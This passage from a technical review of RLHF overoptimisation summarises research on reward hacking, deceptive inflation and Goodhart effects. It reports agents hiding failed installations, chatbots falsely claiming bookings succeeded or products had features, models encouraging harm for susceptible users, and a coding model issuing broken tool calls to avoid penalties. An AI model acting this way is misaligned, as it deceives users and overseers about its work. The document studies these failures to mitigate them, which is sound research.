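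In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit that depends on them. The agent can install CUDA with an option that suppresses error messages. Suppose the CUDA installation fails half the time. Working drivers earn 1 point and working CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing them and that it hid a failed CUDA installation.

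| What happened | What the log shows | True utility | Apparent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −2 |

The last two cases look the same to the rater, so both appear to be worth −2, the average of −5 and 1. Raters therefore prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 88% of the time, although the hidden one is a point worse. Averaged over successes and failures, the true and apparent utility of an agent that shows its errors are both 3.5. An agent that hides them has a true utility of 3.0 but an apparent utility of 4.5, so strong optimisation favours hiding.

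The rater in this example is already quite suspicious. Hiding failures stops benefiting the agent only if the rater believes there is a more than 5/6 chance that a silent log conceals a failure. Once the agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides its failures, the correct probability is 1, and a rater who knew this would no longer be fooled. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knows exactly how the model behaves gives feedback that is right on average. But training changes the model's behaviour, so a belief that was accurate for the base model can be badly wrong for the trained one.

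### Looking better and paying to look good

For any model, average apparent utility equals average true utility, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. Suppose RLHF produces a model that looks better than the best possible model but is really worse. Lang and colleagues' main theorem states that the rater must then, on average, overestimate this model more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. A model can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without any intention to deceive, because the definition refers only to the rater's errors and the reward.

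Overjustification means giving up true utility to make good work visible. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The NumPy installation succeeds half the time, and by default a success leaves no message. The agent can ask for a detailed log that proves the success, but the user would rather not read it. Suppose Python alone is worth 1 point, Python with NumPy is worth 6, or 5 with a detailed log, and a failed attempt brings the total to 0. Trying to install NumPy is then worth 3 points on average without the log and 2.5 with it.

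If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means success, a silent log looks worth 1.5. The quiet installation then looks worth 0.75 on average and the detailed one 2.5, so training favours the detailed log. If the rater thinks the chance is 90%, a silent log looks worth 5.5, and the agent does best by not attempting the installation. Telling raters to be more sceptical therefore replaces one failure with another.

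A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could account for them when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, and it corrected three. The correction failed in the CUDA example with the numbers given above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed therefore fits the data as well as the true reward does. In practice the developer would also have to estimate the raters' beliefs, which differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a long computer session.

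### An experiment with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people, using two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which outputs came from the trained model.

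For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward fitted to general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward for the programs. A pilot study had shown that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

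| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely increased. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

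The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set.

A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct outputs, accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

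The result on passages may exaggerate the danger. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If the model did not see the passage, it had little room to become more accurate and could hardly support its answer without inventing evidence. The programming task doesn't have this problem, but its reward was a deliberately crude imitation of human checking. Both experiments used small models, and the evaluators had little time and judged only whether an output was right or wrong. Evaluators with more expertise or a full hour might have caught many of the errors, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

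### When a few users are easily influenced

Chatbot users, unlike most paid raters, reveal a good deal about themselves to the model as they talk to it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on users' own ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI had added before it withdrew its GPT-4o update. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

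One of their tasks is a direct case of partial observability. A user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, simulated users asked for support with a personal problem. Most rewarded sound advice, but a small share rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to these users while responding properly to the others. This can happen to a small group because whatever users reveal about themselves is part of the prompt, and training favours the responses that score highest for that prompt. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this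 model from the original.

Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. Their experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback does, but not how common such feedback is. The model also needs some cue in the conversation to tell the susceptible users from the others. In the main experiment, descriptions of the susceptible users implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. Models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar harmful behaviour when all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback.

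### Feedback before and after the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared these immediate ratings with ratings people give once they know the outcome. In its main setting, a chatbot helps a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but the customer can learn them only by asking the chatbot. The customer's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing, −1 if the purchase lacks the feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

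Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the remedy simulates them. A language model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot, makes a decision, finds out whether the product has the feature, and only then judges the service. Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the customer. They trained some chatbots, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on these delayed judgements and others on the same customer's immediate judgements. They then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot.

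| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: immediate rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Real people: immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real people: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real people: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

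When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, simulated customers' ratings rose but their true utility fell, leaving the chatbot worse than the base model. On average, both simulated and real customers would have done better to buy nothing. The remedy recovered 0.89 points of utility with simulated customers and 0.59 with real people. Real people gave the two chatbots almost equal immediate ratings, so a developer relying on those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better one.

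The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own underlying model predicted them, utility still reached 0.12. A false claim about a television doesn't change whether the simulated purchase has 8K resolution, so the chatbot gains nothing from the claim.

Liang and colleagues also prove how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of the consequences. Suppose the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The rater's estimate of the difference in value between two responses is then wrong by at most

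γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.1 times the reward's range after 20 steps and 0.05 times that range after 50. To judge advice whose effects take years to appear, the rater would need to see years ahead. The theorem also assumes that the rater sees the consequences correctly, but a simulation of a medical treatment, for example, could be wrong in ways that matter.

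*Machine Bullshit*, by the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examines what the chatbots had learned. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it told the customer that the product had the desired feature. When the product lacked the feature, training on immediate feedback raised the rate of this claim from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the chatbot had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

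To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims to customers. After training, the index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because the claims had stopped following the probabilities. The training had changed what the model told customers more than what it could report when asked directly. Misleading statements that were literally true also became more harmful, each lowering the customer's utility by 0.89 points, compared with 0.49 before training.

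*Machine Bullshit* doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because it reuses the same trained models. Language models supplied all the training feedback in both papers, and the people in the shopping study chose among prepared questions and read prepared replies. The outcome is also unusually easy to check when someone is shopping for one required feature. On a broader set of 2,400 requests for advice, the share of replies that a language model judged to contain each kind of misleading language rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points.

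### Help for the rater

Developers can also give raters more information when they judge. They could inspect a few responses fully and many others less thoroughly, as Lang and colleagues suggest, or give raters an AI assistant, though an assistant may not help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) considers people who check facts on examples where the AI has low confidence and is less accurate than they are. The AI's verdicts could mislead them, or they might realise that they know better and ignore the verdicts. But the search results and quotations the AI collects could be useful even when its verdict is wrong.

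Advice from an assistant can raise or lower a rater's accuracy, depending on how the rater uses it. Suppose the rater is right 80% of the time and the assistant 70%, with independent errors. A rater who always defers drops to 70%, and one who ignores the assistant stays at 80%. The two disagree on 38% of items. If the rater rechecks those items and is right on 80% of them, overall accuracy rises to 86%. But if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the rater, there is no disagreement to prompt the rater to recheck them.

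Optimisation favours responses whose faults both the rater and the AI assistant miss, so the mistakes they share matter more. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Williams and colleagues tried a related safeguard, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

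## How true quality rises and then falls as optimisation grows

Even if raters were unbiased and could see everything that mattered, the learned reward would still be an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Errors in that estimate alone can make quality rise and then fall as optimisation grows, as in the earlier example with the polished fabrication.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was the first study to trace this pattern in language models using human judges. The researchers trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same learned reward but different KL penalties. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with those supplied in the dataset. The summaries improved under light optimisation, then got worse as optimisation increased. Under the heaviest optimisation, the learned reward was anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

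### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

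Two formulas fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the base model's average gold score to zero. Then

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × log d)

The constant a determines how fast quality rises at first, and c determines how fast the gains erode. (Gao and colleagues write α and β for a and c; their β is not the optimisation strength.) Both depend on the optimisation method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. But with reinforcement learning, the constant a could be held at one value for reward models of every size, and c was smaller for larger models.

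Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the base model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Finding the peak by hand

For best-of-N with illustrative values a = 1 and c = 0.25, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which has slope 1 − 0.5d. The slope is zero at d = 2, so the score peaks at a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats, where it equals 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1. In general, the peak is at d = a/(2c) and its height is a²/(4c). Halving c therefore doubles the best achievable score and allows four times as much KL divergence before quality falls.

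The KL formula for best-of-N, log N − (N−1)/N, converts these distances into numbers of draws:

| Draws (N) | KL from the base model (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few draws, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. The score returns to zero only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws per prompt. With these constants, a developer who used too many draws would waste computing power and lose some quality, but would be unlikely to end up with something worse than the base model.

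Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-N can. Its gold-score curve peaks at d = exp(a/c − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other. When they plotted gold score against learned reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

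A KL penalty slowed the model's movement away from its starting point, but did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not overoptimise sooner.

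Outside such experiments, a developer has to find the peak without a gold score for every response. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best N, true quality and log u have zero covariance among the selected responses, where u is a response's rank by learned reward, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. To use this condition, a developer must know how true quality varies with rank, which requires trustworthy judgements of at least a sample of responses.

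### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the learned reward does not necessarily make quality fall. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Among responses with learned reward r, average true quality is then

r × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of quality. The reward exaggerates the improvement, but quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause most of the fall, probably that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the learned reward is a poorer guide. (Noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution can behave differently.)

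Random mistakes in the labels can still cause true quality to fall, because a reward model fitted to fewer reliable labels is less accurate on unfamiliar responses. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of labels for a 7-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 prompts to collect comparisons. The sources were 16 crowdworkers; 13 simulated raters built from language models, with a quarter of their choices reversed at random; and GPT-4 with one fixed prompt, which gave much more consistent answers.

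With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy simulated raters, the trained model's win rate rose and then fell as learned reward increased, but it did not fall with the consistent GPT-4 labels. Random reversals alone seemed to produce the fall, though the fall was strongest when they were combined with the 13 different raters. If reversing a quarter of labels quadruples the number needed, as estimated earlier, 10,000 labels with a quarter reversed are about as useful as 2,500 clean ones.

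The GPT-4 result looks better than it is, because GPT-4 also judged the finished models, so any taste peculiar to GPT-4 counted as quality. GPT-4 rated best-of-1,024 much higher than reinforcement learning, but human judges preferred reinforcement learning. Dubois and colleagues also had people compare several of the models with an older OpenAI model. The model trained with reinforcement learning on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% of the SFT model it started from. Equivalent models won 50% when trained on GPT-4's consistent labels and 55% when trained on crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers' labels were far noisier than GPT-4's, but they reflected what human judges wanted.

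Lambert describes another experiment that separates the effects of limited data from those of bias. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model's score from the first reward model kept rising, but its score from the second did not. The language model was exploiting errors that the first reward model did not share with the second, since biases common to both halves would have raised both scores.

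### DPO and its relatives

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven optimisation strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the researchers let a model move far from the base model, it often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

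Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape they found for best-of-N, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't settle its exact form.

The smallest model moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. DPO can always reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. IPO aims for a fixed gap, so it pushes the model less to keep moving.

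A developer cannot find the best stopping point from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the win rate and how accurately the model's implicit reward predicted people's choices. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better. They attribute the decline to comparisons that constrain the model too little. DPO's loss depends only on the recorded responses, so models that fit the choices equally well can differ widely in the other responses they write.

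### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

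In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula that combines the amount of data with the amount of optimisation. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A given response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and may move at most K nats from a base model that chooses without regard to reward. The average gain in true reward is then at most

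σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The first half of the proof limits the gain by K. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f, a standard inequality states that

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q)

Let P describe the trained model and Q the base model, and let f be t × (true reward − μ) for some positive number t. The base model's choice is independent of the rewards, so the reward it obtains is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

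gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The bound has the same square-root form as the initial rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

The second half bounds the gain in terms of the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons, so the expected reward of each is just μ. The model therefore cannot do better than pick the best suitable response that appeared in the comparisons. High values of a normal distribution are so rare that the expected maximum of many draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The same calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, gives the second bound.

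Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and use all M comparisons to compare every pair once, which ranks the responses completely. The learner then draws a random group of about exp(K) suitable responses and picks the highest-ranked. For large budgets, this achieves at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper bound. The method also works if the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because each response's errors average out over its many comparisons.

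The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows with log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, about 2.3 more nats of optimisation are useful, and optimising beyond that brings no gain.

The theorem alone implies a plateau, not a fall. The learner in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so unfamiliar responses get average scores and selecting for high scores does not favour them. A neural network extrapolates instead, and gives some unfamiliar responses high scores by mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a way to bring best-of-N closer to the ideal by subtracting an estimate of each score's uncertainty from the score. The estimate comes from a second network, trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The subtraction makes best-of-N less likely to select unfamiliar responses. In the paper's experiments,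 quality kept improving with this method as N grew, while with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell.

### What 500 times more data buys

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They then used each trained model for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any N.

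They fitted this peak gain with the form A + B × f(M), where A and B are constants, and tried four functions f. For the smallest reward model, the fits explained these shares of the variation:

| Function of the number of comparisons | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The growth is clearly slow, but for this reward model the first two functions fit almost equally well. For the two larger reward models, trained on noise-free labels, √(log M) predicted the results significantly better than log M. The same form also fit when best-of-N was replaced with the exponential reweighting that RLHF approximates.

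In another set of runs, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones. The square-root-logarithm form still explained 94.7–96.3% of the variation, though log M did very slightly better for the smallest reward model. More data still raised the peak despite these errors, as the earlier analysis of random mistakes would suggest.

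As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, log M grows from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root grows by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. The gain may grow by a different factor, because the fit includes the constant A. Doubling the square-root term from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found similarly slow returns on a different measure, with each doubling of the data raising the accuracy of its reward models by about 1.1 percentage points.

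Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers also chose the best N for each reward model using the gold scores on the test prompts, so a developer without those scores should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

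In these experiments, more unbiased comparisons raised the peak, and quality fell when optimisation went beyond what the data could support. Feedback itself did not cause the harm. But the labels lacked the shared human biases described earlier, because the gold model's score was defined as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between labels and what people actually want would be another source of overoptimisation, which their method cannot detect. With such a mismatch, more data might not raise the peak in true utility.

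### A coding model trained on its users' reactions

Collecting fresh judgements as the model changes can support more optimisation. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds c × d × log k to the final gold score. This assumes that a and c stay the same in every round, and the formula must stop holding when the rounds become very short.

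Cursor, which makes a code editor, applies a rapid version of this idea to its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each round uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, so the data closely match the model's present behaviour.

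Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. One involved tool calls, which the model must format correctly to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. If the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded one in effect earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as failures. With these rewards, a broken call then earns −1, which is worse than the average for any attempt with some chance of success.

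The other case was harder to notice because a good assistant does ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if they had not spotted the trend and changed the reward.

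More data of the same kind would not have solved either problem, because the faults lay in how Cursor converted reactions into rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such faults easier to find, because real users notice when the model stops doing its job, while a simulated test records only a higher score. That helps only when users can see the failure and show that they are dissatisfied. Users often rewarded the flattery of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

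Cursor's live training still appears to have helped overall. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. As in OpenAI's A/B test, the first two measures are user reactions, so they are weak evidence of better code.

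## Which reward errors stay harmless if optimisation is limited

Developers limit optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the base model, sampling fewer responses or stopping training early. How well these limits protect users depends on the kind of error in the learned reward. Some errors never lower true utility, however strong the optimisation. Others do harm only when optimisation exceeds a certain strength, and a few can do harm even when the trained model differs little from the base model.

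### Rewards that rank every response correctly

Suppose the learned reward ranks the responses to each prompt correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong. Reward and utility then rise together, so their covariance can't be negative, whatever the probabilities of the responses. The covariance rule then implies that true utility never falls as β grows, provided training reaches the exact optimum. Best-of-N is also safe, because it uses only the ranking.

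Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard. They call a learned reward hackable if it scores one model above another while true utility ranks them the other way round. The reward in this table ranks every response correctly but is still hackable:

| Response | True utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
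| C | 2 | 2 |

A model that always gives B has a utility of 1 and a reward of 1.5. A model that gives C 60% of the time and A 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. Switching from the second model to the first would therefore raise the reward but lower the utility.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a model can mix its behaviours in any proportions, only two kinds of reward are unhackable: a constant one, which is useless, and one that ranks all models exactly as true utility does. In the table, the gaps between the responses' rewards would need to be in the same proportion as the gaps between their true utilities. Otherwise the reward will misrank some mixture of a better and a worse response, as it does the mixture of A and C.

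Useful exceptions exist when the number of possible behaviours is finite. For example, suppose a robot can either clean or ignore each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, but a reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms.

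A hackable reward can be harmless. With the reward in the table, RLHF never lowers utility and eventually settles on C, the best response. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that hackability doesn't determine whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, since it counts changes that training is unlikely to make.

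### Enormous errors on rare responses

The learned reward is U + X, where U is true utility and X is the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome of optimising this reward depends on how common extreme errors are. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise.

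Take a base model whose responses all score 0, except for one rare response with an enormous reward x. To raise the average reward by about 10, training must raise this response's probability from its base value q to p = 10/x. The cost is

KL = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/x², with a light one, where q = exp(−x).

| Tail | Reward x | New probability p | KL cost (nats) |
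|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| Light | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires less KL divergence as the overrated response becomes rarer. In the second row, the model gives that response once in 100,000 times, so users get almost exactly what the base model would have given them. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed on the base model's responses, some models achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true utility is light-tailed, the utility of such models approaches the base model's as the divergence shrinks. A KL limit therefore can't guarantee that a higher reward reflects a real improvement.

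Other models also have a high reward, so training may not find these. The exponential formula for RLHF can't show whether it will, because its normalising constant Z(x) is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed errors do no harm if they are also independent of true utility. The weight that RLHF gives a response is then

exp(β × (U + X)) = exp(β × U) × exp(β × X)

Since the error X is independent of utility U, the factor exp(β × X) has the same average at every level of utility. RLHF therefore changes the distribution of utility exactly as it would if the reward had no error. As the KL penalty weakens, average utility rises without limit if utility has no upper bound. X must have light tails for the average of exp(β × X) to be finite.

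An error can average zero at every level of utility without being independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has a variance of 4 for responses with a utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. As a system raises the reward threshold for accepting responses, eventually nearly all those it accepts are mediocre ones with large positive errors. Average utility then approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because responses with a utility near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. If the error instead affected only responses with a utility between −3 and −2, the same selection would drive average utility down to −2.

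### The tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate, but the best they found scored only 2.24, and the chatbot's probability of writing it was about exp(−1,340). Making the chatbot produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A heavy tail would instead allow enormous gains with little divergence. However, a better search might have found higher scores.

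If reward errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, overoptimisation would not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on utility, because text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked in practice.

A developer can remove a heavy tail of extreme scores by capping the reward. This is safe if those scores are mistakes, but harmful if they reflect real stakes. For example, a trading system would have no incentive to choose a large loss over a huge one if both received the same capped penalty.

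### Why a chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the gain in utility, given earlier, requires only a positive correlation ρ between reward and utility on the base model's responses, not independence. The bound is the gain in reward minus √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), all divided by ρ.

This can be shown by measuring reward and utility in standard deviations from their base averages. The reward then equals ρ times utility plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with utility on the base model and has variance 1 − ρ². In the worst case, training raises the reward mainly by raising this remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the remainder's rise to √((1 − ρ²) × χ²), so any further gain in reward must come from higher utility.

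KL divergence gives no such limit. Suppose the remainder comes only from one rare response, as in the two heavy-tailed rows above. The remainder's variance, q × x², is 1 in both rows, and training raises its average by 10 standard deviations. Between the rows, the KL divergence falls from 0.08 nats to 0.00015, but χ² stays at about 100, and its square root gives the shift of 10.

The guaranteed gain is modest. For any model, it is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ × √χ², which is 0.27 standard deviations of utility when ρ = 0.5 and χ² = 1.

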